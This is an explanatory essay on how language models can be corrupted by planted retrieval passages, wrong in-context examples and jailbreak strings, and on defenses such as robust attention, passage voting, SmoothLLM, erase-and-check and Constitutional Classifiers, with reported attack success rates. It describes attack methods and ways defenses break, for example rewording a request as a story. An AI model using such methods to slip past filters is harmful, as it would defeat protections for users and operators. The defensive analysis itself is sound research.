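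Suppose a model reads ten passages of 150 tokens each, and an attacker has changed one token in one of them. If we count passages, the contamination fraction ε is 10%. If we count tokens, it is 1 in 1,500, or about 0.07%. If we count messages and all ten passages arrive as one search result, ε is 50%, because the model reads only two messages, the user's question and the search result.

A planted passage's length can also raise the corrupted fraction. A planted passage of 4,000 tokens among nine ordinary ones is a tenth of the passages but three quarters of the tokens. Its length doesn't matter if the system gives each passage one vote, but it may dominate the result if the system averages over tokens.

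The most useful unit for measuring corruption is usually whatever takes the attacker effort to add or change. Someone who gets a web page into a document collection can write as much on it as he likes, so a limit on the number of bad tokens would not describe what he can do. The natural unit is therefore the passage for retrieval, the example for a prompt with worked examples, and the token for an attacker who can only swap words.

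In a jailbreak, the user writes the whole request, so the corrupted fraction ε is 1 whatever unit it is measured in. The model must then rely on its training and the operator's instructions, much as a statistician with worthless data must rely on prior knowledge.

### Attention as a weighted mean

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and updates these vectors in a series of layers. Most of the exchange of information between tokens happens in components called attention heads. To update one token, a head gives each token j that it can draw on a score sⱼ and a value vector vⱼ, and computes

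z = Σ aⱼvⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(sⱼ)/Σᵢ exp(sᵢ).

The weights aⱼ are positive and sum to 1, so z is a weighted mean. The model scores each token j by comparing its vector with the vector of the token being updated, and a formula called softmax turns these scores into the weights.

In a mean of ten readings, a bad reading has a weight of one tenth, whatever its value. In attention, a token's content affects both its value and its weight. If ten tokens have equal scores, each has a weight of 0.1. If one of them scores 5 points higher than the other nine, its weight is e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or 94%, and the head's output is nearly a copy of that token's value.

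However, the output can't move arbitrarily far. A weighted mean lies within the range of the values that go into it, and most models rescale their vectors before each attention step, which bounds those values. Attention therefore never breaks down in the strict sense, just as Davies and Gather's cut-off estimate never does. This bound gives the user little protection, since an answer can change from Everest to Fuji without any vector becoming large. For text, we therefore have to measure how much corruption it takes to change the answer, rather than how much it takes to make the error infinite.

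### Concentrated weights and one-token changes

Even when the task does not require it, training tends to make attention weights uneven. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, studied a simplified attention head that learns both its scores and its values. All tokens start with equal weight. If one token's value points slightly more towards the right answer than the weighted average does, training raises that token's score. The token then gets more weight, so training changes its value faster and its lead grows.

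They proved that in a two-class problem, one token eventually gets all the weight, although many solutions with more evenly spread weights would fit equally well. This happens slowly, because the bound on the other tokens' weights falls only with the logarithm of training time. When the head has to match a target vector under squared error, the concentration stops partway. In their experiments, the concentration did not appear when they replaced softmax with a function that handles each score separately. The proof assumes that the values can change independently, which is not true in a real network. But in a comparison of two 7-billion-parameter language models, the one with softmax also had much more concentrated attention.

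To test how this affects robustness, Varre and colleagues divided a vocabulary into equal groups and built each input from the tokens of a single group, which the model had to name. Any one token reveals the answer, so a majority vote over tokens would stay correct until about half of them had changed. But in a network with one layer and one attention head, replacing one well-chosen token could easily change the answer. This weakness gradually disappeared as they added heads and layers. Each head still concentrated on a few tokens, but those tokens differed between heads.

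Large language models have many layers and attention heads, so this experiment does not show that one token can usually flip their answers. Heavily concentrated attention is also not always dangerous, because it often falls on the first token of the input (an "attention sink"), which someone who plants a document further down does not control.

### One wrong example among eight

A language model can learn a new rule from a few worked examples in its prompt. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) tests what happens when one of those examples follows a different rule. In one task, the model had to work out which arithmetic operation an unfamiliar symbol stood for. In the other, it had to learn the meanings of invented words. Without examples, the four models tested did no better than chance, so they couldn't rely on their training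 alone.

One wrong example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58. Accuracy still fell when there were eight examples and seven supported the right rule. Among the arithmetic answers that changed from right to wrong, 81% in one model and 71% in another followed the wrong example's rule.

A method that followed the majority of the examples would have lost nothing, while one that followed a random example out of eight would have lost about 12 points. The average loss is roughly what one might expect if every example had equal influence, although the average also includes prompts with fewer than eight examples. The 58-point loss is clearly too large for equal influence, because the bad example was always in the minority.

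The damage also depended on where in the prompt the bad example appeared, whereas the order of the readings makes no difference to a mean or a median. Jiao and colleagues traced this to heads in the early and middle layers that give some positions much more attention than others. In those layers, the models' internal vectors encoded both rules. In the late layers, where the model forms its answer, other heads reduced support for the correct rule. Disabling a few of these heads improved performance by more than 10%.

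These models were small, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The larger ones in this range still had the problem, but much larger models may handle such conflicts better.

### Robust estimators inside the network

If attention is a mean, a designer could try replacing it with something more robust. Hou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ProTransformer*, start from the fact that the output of an attention head is the vector z that minimises Σ aⱼ‖vⱼ − z‖², a weighted sum of squared distances. They replace the square with a penalty ρ that grows more slowly, as Huber did for single readings. The new layer first computes the ordinary output and then repeatedly reweights the tokens:

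new z = Σ aⱼwⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼwⱼ, where wⱼ = ρ′(rⱼ)/(2rⱼ) and rⱼ = ‖vⱼ − z‖.

Their most successful penalty, the minimax concave penalty (MCP), levels off at a distance γ. It gives a value at distance r a weight proportional to 1/r − 1/γ up to γ, and zero weight beyond that. With γ = 4, a value at distance 1 gets three times the weight of a value at distance 2, and a value at distance 4 gets none. Three rounds of reweighting are usually enough, and the layer works in an already trained network.

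In one test, BERT, an early language model, had to sort news articles by topic while an attack called TextFooler replaced words with near-synonyms.

| Version of BERT | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 94.2% | 19.7% |
| Huber penalty | 94.2% | 24.2% |
| MCP | 93.2% | 39.2% |
| Ordinary attention, adversarial training | 94.1% | 42.1% |
| MCP, adversarial training | 94.0% | 56.8% |

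Without adversarial training, MCP lowers accuracy on clean text by one percentage point and raises accuracy under attack by 19.5 points. Three rounds of the defense increased the average running time from 6.1 to 14.3 milliseconds. Huber's penalty, which always gives distant values some weight, helped much less.

The robust method may lose little accuracy on clean text because the task is to classify news articles. Many words in an article indicate its topic, so the model can still identify it without a few of them. In a contract, one "not" may decide the answer, and a robust average could give that word little weight if its value vector lies far from the rest.

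The layer also reduced the success rate of one jailbreak against the chatbot Vicuna to 1.8%. That attack adds a meaningless string of characters to a harmful request. Downweighting the string may work even though the user wrote the whole prompt, because the remaining text is still plainly harmful and the model can refuse it. But the attacker prepared these strings against the unmodified Vicuna, so the test was easier than one in which the attacker targets the new layer.

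Hou and colleagues prove that each round of reweighting never increases the total penalty, but they do not prove any limit on how far an attacker can move the result. A robust penalty corrects for extreme values, but the weights aⱼ still come from ordinary attention. Under the plain-distance penalty, a corrupted token with more than half of the weight determines the output completely, and the penalty treats the uncorrupted tokens as outliers.

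### What a breakdown guarantee covers

An earlier method does have a breakdown theorem. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) studies networks that classify linked items, such as scientific papers that cite one another. These networks update each item's vector by averaging over its neighbours, so an attacker can distort the result by adding false links to misleading neighbours. In one example, the ordinary average moved outside the region spanned by the sound neighbours once about a quarter of the inputs were false.

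Their replacement is a smooth version of the medoid, the data point with the smallest total distance to all the others. The soft medoid is a weighted mean in which point i has a weight proportional to

exp(−(total distance from i to all points)/T).

As T approaches zero, the result approaches the medoid, and as T grows, it approaches the mean. The breakdown point is 1/2 at every finite T. To see why, suppose c sound points are at zero and b bad points are at distance p. Each bad point has a total distance of cp to the other points, and each sound point has a total distance of bp, so the weight of a bad point relative to a sound one is exp(−(c − b)p/T). If c is larger than b, this ratio shrinks faster than p grows, so the bad points' influence approaches zero as they move farther away.

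The theorem guarantees only that the error is finite. With nine sound points at zero and one bad point, the largest error the attacker can cause is about T/200, which grows without limit as T increases. The theorem also covers only one averaging step in one layer. It does not guarantee that the final classification stays the same, because even a limited shift in a vector may move it across the boundary between two classes.

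When the points have different weights, the guarantee holds as long as the bad points have less total weight than the sound ones. This condition is reasonable for a network whose weights come from the pattern of links. The guarantee is much weaker for a language model, because one planted token with a high score can take 94% of the attention.

Experiments on graphs are nevertheless encouraging. Hou and colleagues compared several methods on a network of scientific papers, adapting the attack to each defense. At the largest attack budget, a standard neural network classified 48% of the papers correctly, one using the related soft median 58%, and one using their own robust attention 67%. Before the attack, all three were about 85% accurate.

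OpenAI says its newest language models resist malicious instructions better because of adversarial training. An automated attacker called GPT-Red writes these instructions, and OpenAI trains its models to ignore them while still completing legitimate tasks.

### How often planted instructions succeed

OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to test its models against indirect prompt injection and against direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the operator's instructions.

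| Model | Indirect attacks that succeed | Direct attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | not reported here |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.20% | 0.21% |

The GPT-5.6 figures are from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), and the Astra figures are from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The last two rows are from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), as reported by the journalist 鲍 in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. The article gives them as robustness scores of 97.13% and 95.80% for indirect attacks. If the tests stayed the same between August and October, the newer Luna is slightly easier to attack than the older one.

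Such rates depend heavily on the attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the August update of GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score on an older test of attacks through connected applications, which the company has since retired as too easy. The security firm Gray Swan tried harder attacks, with 15 attempts per scenario, and estimated that at least one would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The repeated attempts may explain much of the difference from the rates in the table.

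How often attacks succeed also depends on the setting. SuperAlign, a website that reports Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Opus 4.6, lists no successes in 200 attempts against a coding agent. Against an agent that operates a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when extra safeguards were off. The programmer Simon Willison describes a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts to extract a secret from an email assistant running the same model all failed. He still advises against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage.

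These sources don't report what share of the text the attacker wrote, so their figures can't go into a table of error against ε like the ones for the median. The figures also cover only instructions that redirect the model. They leave out planted falsehoods like those in *In RAG We Trust?*, which may still change the answers of a model trained to disregard commands.

### Is an undefended model like the mean?

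One bad item can corrupt an undefended model's answer, as it can a mean, even when the large majority of the text is sound. The model can be even more vulnerable than the mean, because adding sound text may dilute the bad item less. In a mean, one bad reading in 1,000 has a hundredth of the weight of one in ten. In attention, a token that must score 5 points higher than nine others to take 94% of the weight must score only 9.7 points higher to take the same share from 999 others. The lead an attacker needs grows with the logarithm of the amount of sound text.

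Unlike the mean, attention can also give an input almost no weight. A token that scores 5 points below each of nine others gets less than a thousandth of the total weight. Training can therefore teach a model to disregard an attack that used to control it, without changing the formula for attention. GPT-Red found attacks that present the model with fake reasoning. The Hacker News (2026) reports that these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

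A model trained in this way is more like a mean with a rejection rule than a plain mean. But Anscombe could calculate which readings his rule would reject, because he had chosen the cutoff. A language model learns its rule from examples of attacks, and developers can only estimate which attacks it will let through by testing it with more of them.

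## What does voting over separately read passages protect, and what does it cost?

When a language model reads ten passages together, one planted passage can take most of the attention. If the model instead answers from each passage separately and the answers are put to a vote, a planted passage controls only one vote, whatever it contains. On simple questions, this protects most answers against one planted passage in ten, often with little or no loss of accuracy. The loss is larger for long answers, and probably for questions that need facts from several passages. Voting can't protect an answer that only one passage supports.

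### Splitting readings into blocks

The median-of-means estimator limits the influence of single readings in a similar way. It splits the readings at random into blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of the block means. A bad reading can move its own block's mean by any amount but doesn't affect the other blocks. *Generalization Bounds in the Presence of Outliers* (2020) calls a block without bad readings "sane". If there are more than twice as many blocks as bad readings, most blocks are sane even if each bad reading falls in a different block.

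Tolerating more bad readings requires smaller blocks, whose means are less precise. If n readings are split into k equal blocks and a single reading has standard deviation σ, a block mean has standard deviation σ√(k/n). With 1,000 readings, 20 blocks tolerate nine bad readings, and each block mean has a standard deviation of 0.14σ. Tolerating 99 bad readings takes about 200 blocks of five, which raises that standard deviation to 0.45σ. For data with finite variance, *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* proves a worst-case error proportional to the standard deviation of a block mean, as long as a clear majority of blocks contain no bad readings.

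On clean data, the loss depends on the shape of the distribution. For normal data and many blocks, the estimator has the same 57% extra variance as the median, however large the blocks are. Skewed data also bias the estimator. If the readings follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the median of the block means is 0.993 for blocks of 50 and 0.934 for blocks of five. The error of 0.066 with blocks of five is about twice the standard error of the plain mean of 1,000 readings.

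The best block size m therefore balances two errors. When a fraction ε of the readings is bad, a fraction of about εm of the blocks is bad, which shifts the median by an amount of order εσ√m. Skewness adds an error of order σ/m. The two errors are equal when m is about ε^(−2/3), and the total error is then of order ε^(2/3)σ. For light-tailed data of unknown shape, this is worse than the best possible order, εσ√log(1/ε).

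### How RobustRAG counts votes

Xiang and colleagues designed RobustRAG, a defense that treats each retrieved passage as a separate measurement. By default, it retrieves ten passages and has the model answer the question from each one alone. The model replies "I don't know" if a passage contains nothing relevant.

For multiple-choice questions, the system counts the answers. Free text is harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest". One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords and counts how many answers contain each. For short answers from ten passages, it keeps a keyword if it appears in at least a fifth of the answers, excluding "I don't know" replies. The model then answers the question from these keywords without seeing the passages again.

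Suppose seven honest passages name Everest and one planted passage names Fuji. A keyword must appear in at least two of the eight answers, so the system drops "Fuji". If only four honest passages contain an answer, there are five answers in total and a keyword needs to appear in only one, so "Fuji" reaches the final step along with "Everest".

A second version combines the answers while the model is writing. To choose each token, the system adds up the probabilities the model gives each candidate when it reads each passage separately. One passage can add at most 1 to a candidate's total. If no candidate is far enough ahead, the system uses the token the model would choose without any passages.

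Xiang and colleagues also calculate which answers would stay correct whatever a planted passage said. If one of ten passages is planted, it can't change the result of a multiple-choice question when the winner leads by more than one vote among the nine honest passages. For the keyword version, they identify the keywords whose inclusion the attacker could control, run the model on every combination of them, and record the worst answer. Certified accuracy is the share of questions on which even the worst answer is correct. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with one planted passage in ten.

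| Task | Clean, undefended | Clean, RobustRAG | Certified, RobustRAG | Under attack, undefended | Under attack, RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News questions, multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% | – | – |
| News questions, short answers | 61% | 64% | 34% | 9% | 64% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 57% | 56% | 31% | 33% | 55% |
| Biographies (score out of 100) | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 | 42.4 | 63.4 |

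(The free-text rows use the keyword version. The attack plants a false statement.)

RobustRAG did not clearly lower scores on the question sets, since with 100 questions per set, differences of a few points may be due to chance. It did lower the biography score by almost ten points, because a list of keywords omits much of what a biography should contain. The version that adds probabilities lowered the biography score by only 1.2 points, but its certified score was lower, at 38.8.

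For short answers to news questions, worst-case accuracy is between 34% and 64%. The lower figure comes from the certificate, which counts an answer as wrong whenever it can't rule out a successful attack, and the higher one was measured under only one kind of attack.

### Reading passages in groups

Larger groups give the model more information for each answer, but a planted passage then corrupts more of what the model reads. With Mistral as the model, the probability version of RobustRAG lost seven points of clean accuracy on the news questions. Grouping the passages in threes removed this loss but lowered certified accuracy.

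We can calculate this exchange for ten passages. Suppose the system reads every possible group of s passages and accepts an answer only if a strict majority of the groups gives it. If c passages are corrupted, C(10 − c, s) of the C(10, s) groups contain none of them. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, give the condition for a clean majority, which for ten passages is

C(10 − c, s) > ½ C(10, s).

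| Group size s | Groups | Needed for a majority | Clean if c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 | Corrupted passages tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 45 | 23 | 36 | 28 | 21 | 15 | 2 |
| 3 | 120 | 61 | 84 | 56 | 35 | 20 | 1 |
| 4 | 210 | 106 | 126 | 70 | 35 | 15 | 1 |
| 5 | 252 | 127 | 126 | 56 | 21 | 6 | 0 |

Reading one passage at a time tolerates four corrupted passages. No method can tolerate more if it treats all passages alike and the attacker's passages can mirror the clean ones. When passages are read in groups of five, one corrupted passage spoils exactly half the groups, which leaves the clean groups one short of a majority.

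With ten passages, RobustRAG's non-overlapping groups tolerate as many corrupted passages as overlapping groups do. Overlapping groups do slightly better in larger collections. With 50 passages in groups of three, 17 separate groups tolerate eight corrupted passages, while all 19,600 possible groups tolerate ten. *K-bMOM* (2020) gives a similar rule for median-of-means with blocks drawn at random with replacement. If a fraction ε of the readings is bad, blocks of size s work when (1 − ε)^s is above 1/2. This allows blocks of up to six when 10% of the readings are bad and up to three when 20% are.

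*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that no defense against corrupted training data can avoid this kind of trade-off. It conjectures that if the most efficient learner needs s clean examples to get a prediction right, any defense can tolerate at most on the order of N/s bad examples among N training examples.

### Answers that need several passages, or only one

These counts assume that every clean group gives the right answer, but a clean group can fail when the answer depends on two passages. For example, a question may ask which river flows through a composer's birthplace, when one passage names the town and another names the town's river. Only one of the 45 pairs contains both passages, and only 28 of the 210 groups of four do. Groups must have at least eight passages before most of them contain both, and with groups of eight, a planted passage is in 80% of them.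 Every passage appears in the same share of groups, so if most groups contain a passage needed for the answer, most also contain the planted one.

Voting over groups of passages works better when several passages repeat each fact the answer needs. If five passages name the town and the other five name the river, no single passage gives the answer, but 100 of the 120 possible groups of three contain both facts. If one passage is corrupted, a majority of the 120 groups, 70, still contain both facts and exclude the corrupted passage. With pairs, only 20 of 45 would. The best group size for this question is therefore three or four, although reading passages one at a time tolerates the most corruption on simple questions.

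When only one of ten passages contains the right answer, RobustRAG can still answer correctly if there is no attack, because the other nine passages produce "I don't know". If an attacker plants one passage with a false answer, the true and false answers get one vote each. The votes would look the same if the other answer were true, so no way of counting them can reliably pick the right one.

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG only on questions that a single passage can answer. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, also tested it on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages. The table gives accuracy without an attack, first with no defense and then with RobustRAG.

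| Model | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 71% → 64% | 82% → 87% | 73% → 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% → 67% | 86% → 79% | 76% → 55% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69% → 63% | 77% → 76% | 71% → 55% |

Losses of 16 to 21 points on HotpotQA fit the counting argument. However, Tan and colleagues found no loss on HotpotQA with Mistral, and Vicuna lost 11 points there but even more on the other two datasets. The loss therefore also seems to depend on how well a model answers from isolated passages. The evidence suggests, but does not establish, that voting lowers scores more on questions that need several passages.

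### Comparing passages before the model answers

RobustRAG is slow because the model has to answer from each passage separately. Xiang and colleagues found that responses took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as without a defense, and Quan and colleagues found that they took five to seven times as long. PRA-RAG, which Tan and colleagues published in July 2026, has the model answer only once. In their tests, it took about 6 seconds per question, while RobustRAG took about 26.

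PRA-RAG retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 groups of three. It turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and joins the three embeddings to represent the group. It then measures the angle between every two groups. For each group, it finds the angle within which more than half of all groups lie, and it picks the group for which this angle is smallest, a counterpart of the median. It averages the embeddings of the three passages in that group, giving more weight to those closer to the question, and the model answers from this average. With one planted passage, 35 of the 56 groups contain only clean passages, but with two, only 20 do, which is no longer a majority.

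| Model and questions | Undefended | RobustRAG | PRA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Natural Questions | 61% / 26% | 67% / 66% | 60% / 62% |
| Mistral 7B, MS MARCO | 58% / 33% | 61% / 66% | 57% / 63% |
| Mistral 7B, HotpotQA | 55% / 17% | 57% / 56% | 49% / 37% |
| Vicuna 7B, Natural Questions | 67% / 31% | 48% / 40% | 53% / 49% |
| Vicuna 7B, MS MARCO | 73% / 35% | 59% / 40% | 63% / 68% |
| Vicuna 7B, HotpotQA | 55% / 23% | 44% / 31% | 50% / 49% |

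(Each cell gives accuracy without an attack, then with one planted passage in eight.)

PRA-RAG lowered clean accuracy by 1 to 14 points in these tests. The figures are rough. Elsewhere, the paper gives Mistral's clean accuracy on HotpotQA as 38% instead of 49%, which would make the loss 17 points instead of 6.

The attack success rate, which is how often the attacker gets the answer he wants, was 3% or less for PRA-RAG and 7% to 24% for RobustRAG. On HotpotQA with Mistral, where the rates were 3% and 24%, RobustRAG still answered correctly much more often. PRA-RAG is preferable there only if a wrong answer chosen by the attacker does much more harm than other wrong answers.

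Tan and colleagues certify a limit on how far an attacker can turn the final embedding, rather than certifying accuracy. On Natural Questions, the average limit is about 70 degrees for Mistral and 100 degrees for Vicuna. Two embeddings 90 degrees apart have zero cosine similarity, so these limits don't guarantee that the answer stays the same.

A majority of clean groups also doesn't guarantee that PRA-RAG picks a clean one. To guarantee that, Tan and colleagues assume that the clean groups lie close together and that every group with a planted passage lies clearly outside them. An attacker could try to break this assumption by copying an honest passage and changing only the name of the mountain.

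### Voting on which passages to read

A system can also use the separate answers only to choose passages, then have the model read the chosen passages together. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) does this with a second model that checks every pair of answers for contradictions. It then finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another. If several sets are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked passages.

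ReliabilityRAG avoids most of the drop in score that RobustRAG causes on long answers. With no attack, biographies written by GPT-4o-mini scored 81.0 undefended, 61.2 with RobustRAG and 80.1 with ReliabilityRAG. When the lowest-ranked of ten passages contained a malicious instruction, the scores were 9.8, 61.4 and 79.0, in the same order. Much of RobustRAG's loss on biographies therefore comes from merging answers rather than from reading the passages separately. But ReliabilityRAG discards a passage if the model can't answer from that passage alone, so it would probably discard both the passage that names the composer's town and the one that names the river.

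Ranking can break the tie between one true passage and one planted passage if the true one ranks higher. Xiang and colleagues don't rely on ranking because attackers can manipulate it. Shen and colleagues reply that search engine developers have spent two decades making such manipulation difficult. For larger collections, their system draws 20 samples of two passages from 50, and each passage is 0.9 times as likely to be drawn as the one ranked above it. The top passage is in about 19% of samples and the last in about 0.1%. With GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, accuracy was 68.6% both without an attack and with an attack on the last passage, and 60.8% with an attack on the top passage.

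Shen and colleagues prove that their main method almost always excludes malicious passages if these make up at most a fifth of a large collection and the contradiction checker is accurate enough. The accuracy condition is demanding. With eight honest passages, the checker must wrongly report a contradiction between two honest answers less than one time in 16 (about 6%), and the limit gets stricter as the number of passages grows. The checker they used is wrong about 9% of the time on a standard test of such judgements, though this figure includes other kinds of error, so the comparison is only approximate.

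Quan and colleagues' system selects passages without generating separate answers. It measures how each passage changes the internal state of a second model and subtracts the average change. It then finds the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the results. The system keeps at most five of ten passages, favouring those that agree best with this median and with one another. Accuracy without an attack fell by 0 to 15 points, and attacks with one planted passage succeeded in at most 11% of cases.

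Their theorem guarantees that the five chosen passages are honest, but its conditions are hard to meet. The system subtracts the average, so the ten results sum to zero. The guarantee therefore covers a single planted passage only if it lies more than 11 times as far from the average as any two honest passages lie from each other. Honest passages by different writers are unlikely to be that similar, so the theorem explains little of the good test results.

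### Voting over altered copies of a prompt

SmoothLLM uses voting to defend against jailbreaks that add a string of odd characters to a harmful request. It makes N copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and has the model respond to every copy. It then returns a response that agrees with the majority on whether to refuse. A copy whose added string has changed enough to break the attack serves as a clean group.

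If each copy defeats the attack with probability p, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the probability that the defense works as

Σ C(N, t) pᵗ(1 − p)^(N−t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

With ten copies, this is 99.4% if p is 0.8 but 37% if p is 0.4. Using many more copies strengthens the defense in the first case and weakens it in the second.

The original guarantee assumes that changing a certain number of characters in the adversarial string always defeats the attack. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes this assumption by allowing the attack to succeed on a small share of the altered copies of the prompt. The changes also damage ordinary prompts. If the system alters one character in ten, a five-letter word stays intact only 59% of the time.

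Erase-and-check removes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time, runs a safety filter on each shortened version, and refuses if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker's string is short enough, one version contains only the harmful request, which the filter can judge without interference. But each additional check adds another chance of refusing a harmless request by mistake.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) points out that both guarantees require the hostile text to be at the end of the prompt, in a fragile string for SmoothLLM and in a stretch of limited length for erase-and-check. An attacker who rewords the whole request, for example as a story, leaves no separate string to damage or delete.

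## What do filters for suspicious text give up?

A filter that blocks suspicious text also blocks some harmless text. The best-documented filters against jailbreaks refuse fewer than one ordinary request in 200, but they refuse harmless questions about biology or computer security much more often. Attacks are so rare that most of the requests a filter blocks may be harmless, even if it blocks only a small share of harmless requests.

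### False alarms and misses

A filter chooses between two hypotheses about a text, that it is harmless or that it is an attack. A false alarm blocks harmless text, and a miss lets an attack through. In Anscombe's terms, false alarms are part of the premium, and stopping attacks is the protection.

Most filters score each text and flag it if the score is above a threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless texts follow a standard normal distribution, and those of attacks follow the same distribution shifted up by 4.37. A threshold of 2.67 gives a false alarm rate of 0.38% and a miss rate of 4.4%. Raising the threshold to 3.29 cuts false alarms to 0.05% but raises misses to 14%. With this score, the designer can lower one error rate only by raising the other.

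A different score may lower both the false alarm rate and the share of attacks missed. Let p₀ be the probability of a text if it is harmless and p₁ its probability if it is an attack. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that the best score is the likelihood ratio p₁/p₀. At any given false alarm rate, no test misses fewer attacks than one based on this ratio. Nobody knows p₀ and p₁ for real text, so real filters fall short of this ideal test by an unknown amount.

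### Huber's cap on the evidence

A likelihood ratio test combines independent observations by multiplying their ratios. Huber (1965) pointed out in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* that a single ratio close to zero or infinity can then decide the result. Suppose a filter judges an account by ten messages, and nine of them are each twice as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest user. The product of those nine ratios is 512. An attacker could deliberately write a tenth message that is 10,000 times more likely to come from an honest user, which would lower the product to about 0.05 and lead the filter to clear the account.

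Huber's remedy is to replace each ratio with

max(c′, min(c″, p₁/p₀)),

so that no observation counts for more than c″ or less than c′. If c′ is 1/4, the tenth message only divides the product by four, which leaves 128.

The caps depend on the contamination fraction ε and on how much the two distributions overlap. For two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and centers 2 apart, Huber's equations cap the evidence from one reading at 19 to 1 in either direction if 1% of readings are bad, and at 4 to 1 if 10% are. He proved that no other test has a better worst case than the one with these caps. The proof resembles his theorem on estimation. He found the most harmful bad readings under each hypothesis, and the capped ratio is the ordinary likelihood ratio between the two resulting distributions.

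Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, show how to set the threshold for a chosen false alarm rate α, which Huber did not explain. They build a running product from the capped ratios and flag only when it reaches 1/α. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most α, even if an adversary picks each bad reading after seeing the earlier ones. For a false alarm rate of 0.05%, the product must reach 2,000. With a cap of 4 to 1, that takes at least six readings, however suspicious they are, whereas one could be enough without a cap.

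### How many more readings robustness requires

The May 2026 paper *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* proves that contamination increases the number of readings a test needs by at most a constant factor when the contamination level ε is no more than a ninth of Σ(√p₀ − √p₁)². For larger ε, up to a quarter of the total variation distance between p₀ and p₁, the number can grow to roughly the square of what the test needs without contamination, but no further.

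An example from the paper shows why a filter needs more text when an adversary can alter it. Harmless text consists of two symbols, A and B, in equal shares. Attacks contain 49% A, 50.8% B and 0.2% of a third symbol, C, which never occurs in harmless text. On clean data, about 1,150 symbols are enough to keep the sum of the two error probabilities to 10%, because an attack of that length contains a C nine times out of ten. An adversary who can change 0.1% of the symbols can make C equally common in both kinds of text. The test must then rely on the slight differences in A and B, and it needs about 42,000 symbols. If the adversary can change only 0.05%, fewer than 10,000 are enough.

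Because the number of readings needed can rise so steeply, a small error in ε can ruin the test. The paper proves that, for some pairs of distributions, a test designed for slightly too little contamination gets worse as readings accumulate, until it is no better than chance. Designing for slightly too much is safe but may require far more readings. People who defend systems against attackers rarely know ε to within a few percent.

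A cap also suits some filters better than others. Huber wanted to prevent a small minority of observations from overriding the majority. But a jailbreak filter has to catch a single harmful paragraph in a long, innocent conversation, so the most suspicious passage should be able to decide the result.

### Anthropic's first classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe filters that work this way. One language model reads the user's prompt. Another reads the answer as the guarded model writes it, and stops the answer as soon as its score passes a threshold. Both filters were trained on examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics. The rules on chemical weapons, for instance, permit explanations of school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

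The main threat was a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that gets detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a field. The paper reports on three versions of the system, and their figures are easy to mix up.

| Version | Result against attacks | Refusals of ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, rules on several kinds of weapon | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours | About 44% |
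| Improved, same kinds of weapon | Fewer successes than the prototype on a sample of the testers' prompts | About 1.74% |
| Improved, chemical weapons only | Jailbreak success falls from 86% to 4.4% | 0.38 points more than without the filter |

The thousands of hours of testing were therefore done on a system that refused almost half of all traffic. The chemical-weapons version lowered the success rate of attacks by 81.6 percentage points, but it used 23.7% more computation and refused 0.38 percentage points more conversations. That increase amounts to 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that it was not statistically significant. Refusals rose more on harmless questions about chemistry.

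Anthropic also invited the public to attack a system with rules on chemical weapons. Over about 3,700 hours, four of 339 participants got answers to all eight forbidden questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants got feedback from an automatic grader on whether each answer was detailed enough, which made the task easier than a real attack.

### The 2026 version

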